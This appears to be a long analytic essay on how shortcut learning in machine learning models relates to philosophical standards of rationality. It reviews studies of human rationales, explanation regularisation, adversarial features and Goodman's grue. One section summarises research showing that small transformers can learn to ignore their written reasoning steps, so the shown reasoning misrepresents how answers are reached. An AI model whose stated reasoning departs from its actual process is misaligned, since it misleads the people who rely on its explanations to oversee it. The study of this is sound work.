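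Other results are hard to describe as slips. Some people who had asked to see only the first card then uncovered the last one and saw that it broke the rule. They agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had needed only the first card. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 58 students which of two arguments about Linda was more convincing. One was that "bank teller" is more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that "feminist bank teller" is more probable because Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of the students more. They were reporting an intuition about which inference is good, which is the kind of evidence that Cohen wants to use.

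Stich mainly replies that Cohen assumes everyone has the same competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and people might likewise have different underlying principles of reasoning. Whether they do is a question for research, and Stich thinks the experiments make it very plausible. If they do, Cohen's method would produce several sets of correct principles. Cohen could say that each person's principles are right for that person, but he would then have to approve any stupid inference that somebody's principles allow. He could instead side with the majority, but most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Stich is not tempted to say that this makes ignoring it correct.

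Stich prefers to rely on the considered judgement of experts in the relevant kind of reasoning. This explains why people accept correction from a statistician, though it leaves open how to recognise an expert. His reply succeeds against the claim that irrational competence is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular mistake comes from bad competence. Cohen's distinction remains useful for deciding whether one does. An experimenter who wants to call people irrational, and not just mistaken, should find out whether the error persists when people get reminders, easier wording and time to think.

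### What one has to know to apply each standard

Researchers now apply several of these standards to language models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes logic problems, conjunction problems like Linda's, economic games and questionnaires about habits of thought. Models scored high overall, with larger models scoring higher, and did better in concrete situations than in abstract ones. Many of the tests come from published psychology, so a model can also answer correctly because the answer was in its training data. The standard also changes from test to test. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where two players each do better by betraying the other, a model counts as more rational the more often it betrays. In other games, a group of models counts as more rational the more its members earn together. An overall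 rationality score therefore doesn't show which standard a model met, and applying the different standards requires different information.

| Standard | What one has to know |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The person's beliefs, and how probable the person thinks each of them is |
| Response to reasons | The belief, the evidence the person had, and whether the person held the belief because of it |
| Instrumental rationality | The person's goals, the available options, and what the person believed each option would lead to |
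| Reliability | The process that produced the belief, and how often its conclusions are true in a given environment |

Only the reliability standard requires a record of which conclusions were true, and that record can change when the environment does.

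## Human judgement of a model's reasons, tested against performance

Judging whether a model had good reasons for an answer requires finding out which parts of the input it relied on, then deciding whether those parts support the answer. When the input is a film review, people are good at deciding which words support the answer because they can see what the reviewer thought, but they are bad at identifying what the model relied on because the review doesn't show how the model used it. Researchers have therefore used software to estimate what a model relies on and people to judge the result. Some have also tested whether models that rely on what people find reasonable do better on shifted data.

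### Asking people about single words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, searched for shortcuts in models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Their software works in three steps:

1. It lists the words that seem most important to the model. It estimates importance from attention, the weights that a transformer gives to each word when it combines information from the whole text.
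2. It runs the same model on reviews from another source and moves a word up the list if its importance drops there. "Spielberg" may matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, while "great" should matter in both.
3. It replaces each remaining word with synonyms and discards the word if the model's accuracy hardly changes. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's answer from negative to positive.

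The third step is included because a word can be a good reason in one kind of review but rare in others. "Delicious", for example, is a good reason to rate a restaurant highly but seldom appears in film reviews.

Three crowdworkers then judged each word by reading sample sentences containing it and answering yes or no to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". A "no" evidently counted as confirming a shortcut. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts after each step.

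| Reviews | Important words | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The confirmed words include "sitcom" in film reviews, "patio" and "burgers" on Yelp, and brand names such as Cuisinart in kitchen reviews.

Wang and colleagues define a spurious word causally, as one that correlates with the label without affecting it. Their software looks for such words by comparing datasets and changing the text, as does the later method of Haraguchi and colleagues. People then check the software's list and can reject words but not add them. Haraguchi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe Wang and colleagues' work as defining shortcuts by human judgement.

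The percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the crowdworkers judged the words and not the model. Almost any noun would get a "no", so fifty nouns picked at random from kitchen reviews would probably score close to 100%, even if the model ignored all of them. The only evidence that the model relies on a word comes from the attention weights and the synonym test, and the synonym test has problems. One published example replaces "iPhone" with "ipod", which is a different product. A rare synonym might also confuse a model that did not particularly rely on the original word.

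### How well people find shortcuts

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and asked people to find them. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive training reviews. In another, six first names indicated a positive review, and in a third, male pronouns went with positive reviews and female pronouns with negative ones. None of these features reliably predicted the label in the test reviews.

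Nine graduate students who worked on machine learning or language processing each did three tasks. In each task, they saw ten reviews the model had misclassified and one of three kinds of information about the model. They could also type their own text to see how the model would label it.

| What the students saw | Planted shortcuts found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The training reviews that most influenced the model's answer | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
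| The misclassified review, with the most influential words highlighted | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| The influential training reviews, with the most influential words highlighted | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Most students who saw whole training reviews gave up early. The study is small, but the students were specialists who knew there was something to find, and even with the best display they missed more than half of it. They also only had to find words that went with a label, which is easier than having to decide whether those words were good reasons as well.

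Asking whether a word is a good reason would not always identify a shortcut. Reviews on IMDb sometimes include a rating such as 8/10, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues show that a model trained on these reviews used the rating. When they replaced each rating *r* with 10 − *r*, 34% of the model's predictions flipped. A person would surely agree that "8/10" determines the sentiment. The researchers call the rating an artifact only because they think the model should work out the sentiment from the rest of the text.

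Their work on abusive tweets has a less convincing example. They list "you" among the seemingly irrelevant words that a model relied on, since masking it flipped 13.6% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random word. But whether a tweet is abusive often depends on whether it addresses somebody, so "you" may be a good reason.

### Whether reasonable models do better elsewhere

Wang and colleagues masked the words that people had confirmed as shortcuts, retrained the models and tested them on other kinds of review. If people can identify the words that harm a model on shifted data, accuracy on these reviews should rise.

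| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy without masking | Accuracy after masking in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Kitchen products | 87.43% | 87.72% |
| Films | Electronics | 84.30% | 84.13% |
| Kitchen products | Films | 71.45% | 72.82% |
| Kitchen products | Electronics | 98.22% | 98.60% |
| Electronics | Films | 73.05% | 74.08% |
| Electronics | Kitchen products | 98.79% | 98.79% |

The average gain is about half a percentage point. It comes mostly from the two models that moved from products to films, which makes sense because recognising saucepan brands is little help with films. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. Masking the words only at test time, without retraining, lowered accuracy in four of the six cases.

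On kitchen reviews that contained a confirmed shortcut, accuracy was 99.15% both before and after retraining. The retrained model corrected some of the original model's mistakes, so it must have made as many new ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried their method on a model that uses biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gendered words predicted the occupation. They had also listed words that a model should not use, such as "she" and "mr". The objection to these words is that using them would be unfair, whether or not they predict the label. Masking shortcuts in training cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.48 to 0.86 points, but mainly by reducing accuracy for women from 99.50% to 92.40%. When Wang and colleagues masked the words at test time too, accuracy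 for women was 99.06% and the gap was back up to 4.60 points.

For *GLUE-X* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had people mark the words that justified the label, called a human rationale, in 6,000 reviews from each of three sources. The researchers then estimated which words 19 language models relied on by removing short phrases and measuring how the output changed. They calculated the overlap between those words and the human rationales as an F1 score.

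RoBERTa-large had the lowest overlap with the human rationales, at 11.45, and ELECTRA-small had the highest, at 20.54. Yet on sentiment data from outside the training distribution, RoBERTa-large scored 93.07, slightly above the human annotators' 92.36, while ELECTRA-small scored 89.40. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between overlap and score is about 0.1, so a model's overlap hardly helps predict its score.

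The models differ in size and pretraining, which could hide a benefit from relying on the words people mark. But ELECTRA-large scored five points higher than ELECTRA-small, even though the two share a design and have nearly the same overlap. A fairer test would vary only how much one model relies on the marked words.

### Training a model to use the marked words

Explanation regularisation attempts this. Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. Explanation regularisation adds a second loss for disagreement with human rationales:

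total loss = *L*_class + λ · *L*_expl,

where λ sets how much the second loss counts. To calculate *L*_expl, an attribution method gives each word a score for its influence on the answer, and the loss grows as these scores depart from the words in the rationale. The model can reduce this loss by relying more on the marked words. It can also reduce it by changing in a way that improves the scores while it goes on using other words.

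Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, investigated which of these happens. They trained a transformer on 6,920 short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), with rationales that they derived by an existing heuristic. They used three attribution methods in training:

- **Attention** uses the weights in the model's top layer only.
- **Rollout** combines the attention weights from all layers.
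- **Gradient** measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.

They then checked the trained models with other methods not used in training, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, which shows how well the scores rank marked words above unmarked ones. AUC is given here in percent, and 50 is chance.

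In the joint version, training minimised the sum of the two losses. In the constrained version, it minimised the classification loss while keeping *L*_expl below a limit close to its lowest achievable value. The researchers trained every version 15 times with different random seeds. The table gives the averages, with classification results as F1 scores.

| Training | Agreement, method used in training | Agreement, DecompX | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
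|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, gradient | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Constrained, rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
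| Constrained, gradient | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint training with attention raised agreement with the rationales from 35.6 in the ordinary model to 78.6, and scores improved on all four outside datasets. But DecompX showed almost no change in what the model relied on, and ALTI, another independent method, showed only a modest rise in agreement, from 59.0 to 64.5. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that only the top layer had come to match the rationales. The layers below it have already mixed information between words, so attention to the position of "great" can still pick up information from the rest of the sentence.

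Rollout and gradient take the lower layers into account, so they are harder to satisfy this way. In joint training, agreement for rollout rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, although a model trained on *L*_expl alone reached 89.4. Even so, the average score rose on every outside dataset.

These gains are small and uncertain. With attention, the 2.1-point gain on Movies is only about 1.6 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the averages improved largely because fewer runs went badly, which suggests that the extra loss guards against poor runs.

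The constrained versions with rollout and gradient did change what the model relied on, according to every method, but they also lowered the score on every dataset in the table. The worst case was the gradient version on Movies, where the score fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15.1 between runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that stronger reliance on the marked words does not seem to cause the improvement on shifted data. Comparing individual runs supported this, since a model's agreement with the rationales did not predict its score on outside data.

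That conclusion is well supported, at least for this one model and task. But the constrained rollout model lost 3.3 points on the SST-2 test and only 1.5 to 2.5 points on the outside datasets, so the results don't show that relying on reasonable words makes a model more fragile on shifted data.

The gradient model lost more on shifted data, but its losses grew with the length of the texts. SST-2 sentences average about 25 tokens. The loss was 3.9 points on Amazon reviews (107 tokens), 5.4 on Yelp (168), 7.9 on IMDb (288) and 15.2 on Movies (786). On 50 short Yelp reviews, averaging 84 tokens, the model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. The constraint may have taught it to use single sentences in a way that works badly on long reviews, regardless of which words people would mark in them.

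### Evidence that rationales help

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) had reported much larger gains from joint training with a similar model and the same film sentences. With attention and the same measure of disagreement, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 96.2% on Movies, from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp and from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon. In natural language inference, the best version raised F1 on a new dataset from 46.2 to 55.3.

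They ran each version three times, and the ordinary model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira and colleagues used 15 runs and found a gain about a third as large, so a few bad runs of the ordinary model may explain much of the earlier result. The choice of version also matters. Joshi, Chan and colleagues tried 18 combinations of attribution method and loss, and those with a learned attribution method often did worse than ordinary training, with one scoring 74.7% on Movies.

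Their results on contrast sets are harder to dismiss. A contrast set pairs a real review with a version edited to reverse its opinion. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so it has to respond to the words that carry the opinion. Joint training with attention raised this score from 73.9% to 81.3%. Part of the rise reflects better accuracy on the original reviews, which went from 88.4% to 91.5%, but accuracy on the edited ones rose more, from 85.1% to 89.4%. This is some evidence that the model relied more on the right words, in a way that the attribution methods used by Ferreira and colleagues might miss.

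Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, avoided the problem of a model satisfying the attribution method by leaving that method out of the loss and training on the rationales directly. Their extra loss rewards the model for giving the correct class a high score when it sees only the marked words, and a low score when it sees random words from the same text. They trained only the model's final layer.

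They tested one such model, trained to recognise hate speech, on tweets from another dataset. Performance on the new data rose by 0.47%, while accuracy on the original data fell by 0.8%. Another setting gained 1.32% on the new data and lost 3.64% on the old. Agreement with human rationales rose by about 1.1% in the first case and 0.97% in the second, so the setting with the larger gain on new data agreed slightly less with people. Overall, agreement and performance on the new data still tended to rise together. This supports the idea only weakly, because the gains are small and come from one pair of datasets.

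The results conflict less than the conclusions people draw from them, since moderate pressure towards the rationales improved performance on shifted data in both studies of joint training. The studies differ on the size of the improvement and its cause. Perhaps the extra loss helps by making training more stable, and the particular words hardly matter. When Joshi, Chan and colleagues replaced the rationales for individual sentences with general lists of sentiment words, accuracy on Movies with the gradient method was about the same (95.8% against 95.5%). Training with randomly chosen words in place of the marked ones would test this explanation directly, because any improvement that remained could not come from people's reasons.

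Another explanation is that rationales are useful but crude. A rationale marks each word as either relevant or irrelevant, but some relevant words matter more than others, and an unmarked word can change how a marked one should be read. Joint training encourages a model to rely on the marked words but still lets it use the unmarked ones where they help, which the strict constraint prevents. This would explain why joint training helped and the strict constraint hurt, but none of these studies tested it separately.

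### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

Many language models can write out their reasons for people to judge. For *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), Yang, Glockner and colleagues trained about 700 versions of two language models to give a label and explain it, then tested them on 19 datasets from other sources, covering tasks such as fact-checking and spotting errors in summaries. A separate model scored the explanations by predicting whether people would find them acceptable, and its scores matched human ratings better than three alternatives did. The versions that got more labels right also tended to write more acceptable explanations.

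This may not be the link between good reasons and good performance that the rationale studies had trouble finding, although it looks like it. These models wrote the label first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation can't have helped them choose the label. It is also hard to write an acceptable explanation for a wrong answer, so the two scores would rise together even if the explanations had no connection with how the models chose their labels.

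Reasoning models write their steps before the answer, so the steps can affect it. Whether they do is a separate question, which Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied with small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic. A typical training example was

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The sums use arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. Two decision rules fit such examples perfectly. The model can calculate the answer from the written step, or from the original problem while ignoring the step. Someone reading the output would see the same correct reasoning either way.

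To test which of the two rules a model followed, the researchers replaced the 18 in the written step with a random number. A model's answer should change only if it uses the step. Models trained on clean data used it. The researchers' explanation is that using the step is simpler, because it leaves one operation to do, while the original problem needs two.

They then added errors to the training data by replacing some numbers in the problems and the written steps, while keeping the final answers correct. When errors in the steps passed a certain rate, the models largely stopped using the steps. On longer problems, where the steps were harder to skip, the models kept using them at higher error rates.

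In one experiment, errors affected 1% of the problems and 10% of the reasoning steps. The model first learned to use the step. Later its answers became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and by the end of training it mostly ignored the step. Its written reasoning then misrepresented how it reached its answers, but ignoring the step was more accurate because the problems contained fewer errors. This model would do better than one whose answers followed from its written reasoning if the data shifted to include more errors in the steps, and worse if it shifted to include more errors in the problems. So a model's written reasoning can be misleading even when the model isn't taking a shortcut as defined by out-of-distribution failure.

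The same researchers also tested shortcuts with problems such as (*a* − *b*) × *c* modulo 38. They treat the values 0, 2 and 19 for *c* as a shortcut because they make an answer of 0 more likely, and they conclude that models depend less on the written step when this shortcut is available. Their measure partly guarantees that result. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever number appears in the step, so even a model that follows the step perfectly will give the same answer after the researchers change the number. If *c* is 19, its answer stays the same half the time. If the three values are equally common, such a model would keep its answer in about 52% of these problems, compared with 8% of all problems. A fairer test would change the step only in ways that change the answer that follows from it.

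## Cases in which the two verdicts disagree

The studies of human rationales found no tight link between how reasonable a model's grounds look to people and how well the model does on shifted data. A short argument explains why nobody should expect the two to match exactly:

1. Whether a decision rule is a shortcut depends on its accuracy in two distributions.
2. Whether reasoning is irrational depends on how the conclusion relates to the reasoner's evidence and aims.
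3. Either can change while the other stays the same.
4. So neither verdict implies the other.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, because two definitions can differ and still pick out the same things. For example, "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" describe the same triangles. The argument therefore requires cases in which the two verdicts disagree.

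### One rule in four situations

Suppose Maya sorts reviews in a language she can't read. She has 200 labelled film reviews that contain a certain word, and 190 of them are negative. The word means "worst", but she doesn't know that. She marks every review containing it as negative. Among reviews with the word, she is right on 95% of new film reviews and 94% of hotel reviews, but only 45% of reviews of an insurance company, because customers write things like "on the worst day of my life, they sorted everything out". Someone who could read the language would do well on all three.

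| | Her evidence supports her answers | Her evidence does not support her answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut** (95% on films, 45% on insurance) | She has the film reviews and knows nothing about how insurance customers write. | She has the film reviews, but a colleague has told her that insurance customers use the word for their accidents. She keeps the rule anyway. |
| **No shortcut** (95% on films, 94% on hotels) | She has the film reviews and no reason to think that hotel guests use the word differently. | She has seen no labels and picked the rule because she dislikes the look of the word. |

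The two insurance cases have the same rule and scores and differ only in Maya's information. In the two cases without the colleague's warning or the dislike, she has the same evidence and reasons the same way, and only the new reviews differ. This is what the third step requires.

Film reviews are weak evidence about insurance reviews, so Maya shouldn't be 95% sure of her answers there. But if she has to choose a label, "negative" is still the better guess.

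The two verdicts should still be related in practice. Good evidence makes a conclusion more likely to be true, so well-supported rules should fail less often than rules chosen because they look appealing. The argument's first step also holds only for the performance definition. If a shortcut is a rule that relies on irrelevant features, as Steinmann and colleagues propose, the definition already includes a judgement about reasons.

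### Words that are good reasons but not enough

Cases like Maya's occur in real models. In their search, Haraguchi and colleagues classified "worst" as a shortcut to a negative label and "not" as a shortcut to contradiction, though both words look like good reasons. They explain this with Joshi and colleagues' idea that a word can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it.

In the formal version, let *X* be a feature, *x* its value, *c* the rest of the text and *Y* the correct label. *Y*(*X* = *x*) is the label that would be correct if the feature had the value *x*. The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) for a label *y* are

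PN = P( *Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *c*, *Y* = *y* )

PS = P( *Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *c*, *Y* ≠ *y* ).

Joshi and colleagues average a feature's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency (PS) over many texts, and define its spuriousness as 1 − PS. The film title "Titanic" is almost never necessary or sufficient for the sentiment of a review, although there are exceptions, such as a review that says another film is as good as "Titanic". They place "not" among the features with high necessity and low sufficiency.

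One of their examples shows why even an ideal reader has to use "not". The first sentence is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the second, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If someone covers the "not", no reader can tell whether the sentences contradict each other, because the hidden word could be "also". If the second sentence is instead "The differential will not shrink", it still contains "not", but the first sentence now supports it. A reader who only checked for "not" would call both pairs contradictions and get the second one wrong, so the ideal reader uses "not" together with the verb it negates.

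The same researchers deleted such features from a model's internal representation. Removing information about how many words two sentences share greatly lowered accuracy on the hardest group of examples, while accuracy fell only slightly when they removed information about an irrelevant "!!" they had planted in the data.

Their definition of sufficiency, however, counts the inputs that gain a label when a feature is added but ignores those that lose the label. This is easiest to see in an artificial task they use, where the input is a row of ten symbols. The label is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the first two symbols match, or the symbol 2 appears in the row. Adding a 2 near the end of a row that has none always reverses the label, so the symbol's probability of sufficiency is 1 and its spuriousness is 0. Yet if matching and non-matching rows are equally common, the presence of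 a 2 doesn't by itself help predict the label. "Not" behaves similarly in film reviews, since it turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into mild praise. To judge whether a reader can rely on the word alone, it would be better to measure what share of the texts containing it have the label.

Whether it is irrational to go by "worst" alone depends on what other evidence the reader has. Maya could recognise only one word, but a model receives the whole review, and the rest of it is evidence too. If the model can interpret "day of my life" and ignores it, it fails to respond to its evidence, so it is both taking a shortcut and reasoning irrationally. If its training never taught it such phrases, it is in Maya's position. Anyone who approves of the pattern "worst" → negative after looking only at the word can't tell these two cases apart.

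The two verdicts disagree more clearly in another result from Joshi and colleagues. They trained a model only on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, and balanced the labels so that the overlap carried no information about them. The model then did poorly on pairs that shared few words, especially when the first sentence entailed the second. The researchers suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. For a high-overlap pair it is often enough to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The model succeeded on data like its training set and failed where the intended solution would succeed, so its rule is a shortcut by the performance definition. But nothing here suggests that it relied on a bad reason, and it probably had not learned enough to handle the low-overlap pairs.

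### Patterns that people cannot see

The opposite disagreement would arise over a rule that looks unreasonable but works. The best-known candidates are the fragile image features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which people can't see. In their relabelling experiment, networks learned from altered images that look mislabelled to people. In one of its two versions, the researchers chose each image's new class at random, so what people see in an image was almost useless for predicting its label.

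In the other version, a fixed rule determined the class. For example, every picture of a cat might be labeled "dog" and every picture of a dog "horse". The visible content then predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned only from that content would label real cats as dogs and score about zero on ordinary images.

The researchers tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labeled images from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet is made from a larger collection.

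| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, classes chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because these networks had a perfect visible predictor but still learned enough from the invisible patterns to classify many ordinary images correctly.

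Buckner describes Eric Wallace's objection that the alterations came from a network trained on correct labels, so they could have carried its knowledge into the new training set. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only the fragile features could have carried that knowledge. Their reply seems right, because Wallace's point explains how the information reached the second network, but the information still had to work on real photographs.

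It is less clear that these patterns work on images from other sources. The ordinary test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the test was in-distribution. A pattern could be predictive there and still disappear in photographs taken with different cameras or compressed differently. An adversarial attack certainly defeats the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the patterns are predictive, but leaves open whether a rule based on them is a shortcut.

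Not every adversarial example depends on such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that fool only the network under attack and teach other networks nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, confirmed the original result, then compared the two kinds by slightly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered images, as they had done during training. Of the images from ordinary attacks, 95.1% kept their wrong label. Of those designed to fool only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

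An adversarial attack may insert a pattern that does go with dogs in the training data, so the network has evidence for answering "dog". Other attacks exploit a blind spot peculiar to one network, and nothing in the training data supports the resulting answer. That answer is the better candidate for an unreasonable response, but the blind spot isn't a shortcut, because it doesn't help the network on the in-distribution test. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum.

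The network had a great many labelled images as evidence for the invisible patterns, whereas Maya had no evidence for her rule against a word. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. The patterns strike people as bad reasons because human eyes can't detect them. Whether people should trust a predictive pattern they can't perceive or understand is still an open question.

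### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related problem in 1955, which he called the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds in 2030, and the problem is to explain why everyone expects green.

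*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that what counts as simple depends on the language. In English, "green" seems simpler than "grue" because it doesn't mention a date. But let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green afterwards. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the simple hypothesis is that emeralds are grue, and to call them green, a speaker has to say that they are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

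Machine learning has the same problem. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) observes that learning theory answers Goodman by assuming Occam's Razor, the principle that one should choose the simplest explanation that fits. It warns that this can fail when a model picks up a nonsensical trend. The compression account of Marty and colleagues shows why more data may not help. In this account, learning favours the rule with the smallest total *L* + *ND*, where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* is the number of examples and *D* is the error per example. "Green" and "grue" make the same predictions about observations made before 2030, so *ND* is equal for both, however many examples there are. The choice between them then depends only on *L*, which varies with the language in which the rules are written.

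Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it successfully in predictions, which he called entrenchment. Entrenchment describes what people do, but the record could reflect a historical accident. In 1969 W. V. Quine proposed a reason to trust this preference. Evolution shaped human senses to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive, so the features that seem natural to us are probably useful.

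### Buckner's artifacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) applies this debate to the invisible patterns. Quine gave people some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them, but he did not show that other features are bad guides. He even expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the everyday sense of similarity. If invisible patterns allow better predictions, a follower of Quine has little reason to reject them for being invisible. Birds with four types of colour receptor, for example, see real contrasts in plumage that most people can't.

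Buckner argues that researchers had considered only two options, signal and noise, and had overlooked artifacts. An artifact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, and it can be predictive without being a property of the thing in the picture. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to locate the light source, but there is no bright ring in the scene itself. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where the flickering light through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shape in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

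An artifact can mislead people or be useful to them, depending on whether they know where it comes from. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as it passes, which could mislead someone about the horn, but weather radar uses the same effect to measure speed. People also need to know where an artifact comes from to predict when a rule based on it will fail. For example, someone who understands lens flare can predict, without testing, that a rule that finds the sun by its flare will stop working with a lens that doesn't flare.

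Buckner suggests several ways to identify artifacts:

- **Classifying the features.** Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, provides a start. One of his two kinds combines many weak, fragile features that are useful together. The other mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner compares the second kind to "grue", because a better feature could always replace it.
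- **Triangulation.** If very different learning methods all find a pattern, it is less likely to come from one of them.
- **Intervention.** If changing the pattern changes other things in the world, the pattern is probably real. Treating Buckner's migraine would not have changed the forest.

Li, Wang and colleagues later ran what amounts to a test by triangulation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), although they don't present it that way. They made training images that contained only fragile features or only robust ones, then trained networks on them using ordinary supervised learning and methods that don't need labels, such as restoring a picture from noise. They measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with natural images. On the Tiny ImageNet collection, robust features reached 0.88 with supervised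 learning and 0.86 with picture restoration. Fragile features reached 0.65 with supervised learning but only 0.14 with picture restoration.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of learning. They use "shortcut" in a new sense, because they changed the learning method rather than the source of the photographs. Their finding bears on Buckner's question by making the fragile features look more like artifacts of supervised learning. It doesn't settle the question, since only some methods might be able to detect a real pattern, just as only some eyes can see the plumage.

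Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes seriously the possibility that a network, unlike Hans the horse, might succeed because it has found something important in the data that scientists don't understand. People who judged its reasons would then reject a good rule.

Banning words like "grue" would not remove the problem. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that Goodman used emeralds only as a minimal example, and that a real solution must explain which scientific models deserve trust in general. The same question applies to a rule about the location of a star or the fine texture of a photograph, even though such a rule contains no dates or invented colours.

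### If good reasoning just means reliable reasoning

A reliabilist would reject part of the second premise, because on Goldman's view accuracy also matters to the verdict on the reasoning. Maya's rule is right less than half the time on insurance reviews. A reliabilist who measures reliability where she uses the rule would call her answers there unjustified, even though she had no warning.

The two verdicts would then agree more often, but not always. Suppose the reviews are so garbled that even a fluent reader gets only 55% right, on old and new data alike. Reading them is unreliable, but it isn't a shortcut, because it does no worse than the intended solution. Now suppose a rule falls from 99% to 80% on new data while a fluent reader stays at 98%. Many researchers would call that rule a shortcut, yet a process that is right 80% of the time may be reliable enough to justify a belief.

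The reliabilist also runs into the generality problem. When Maya chooses the word for its looks, the process behind her answers could be described as "marking reviews with this word as negative", which is right 94% of the time on hotel reviews, or as "choosing rules by how words look", which will usually fail. Her answers are justified under the first description but not the second. Most people would choose the second, probably because they already think the look of a word is a bad reason.

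If a reliabilist measures reliability where the reasoner learned rather than where the test takes place, Maya's answers about insurance count as justified, and the verdicts disagree just as they do under the evidence standard. So the argument still holds in a weaker form. Reliabilism makes the verdicts agree in more cases, but not in all of them, and it has the difficulties with deceived believers and unwitting clairvoyants.

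### Whether a model can be irrational

A basic objection to judging a machine's reasoning irrational is that a classifier has no reasons, so it can't have bad ones. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken, not irrational. If classifiers are like thermometers, Haraguchi and colleagues made a category mistake when they called shortcut reasoning irrational.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) offers some support for this. It distinguishes knowing how to do something from having knowledge with a rationale, and argues that deep networks generally produce only the first kind because they are opaque. But opacity only limits what people can find out about a network, so the network may still have a rationale that nobody can state.

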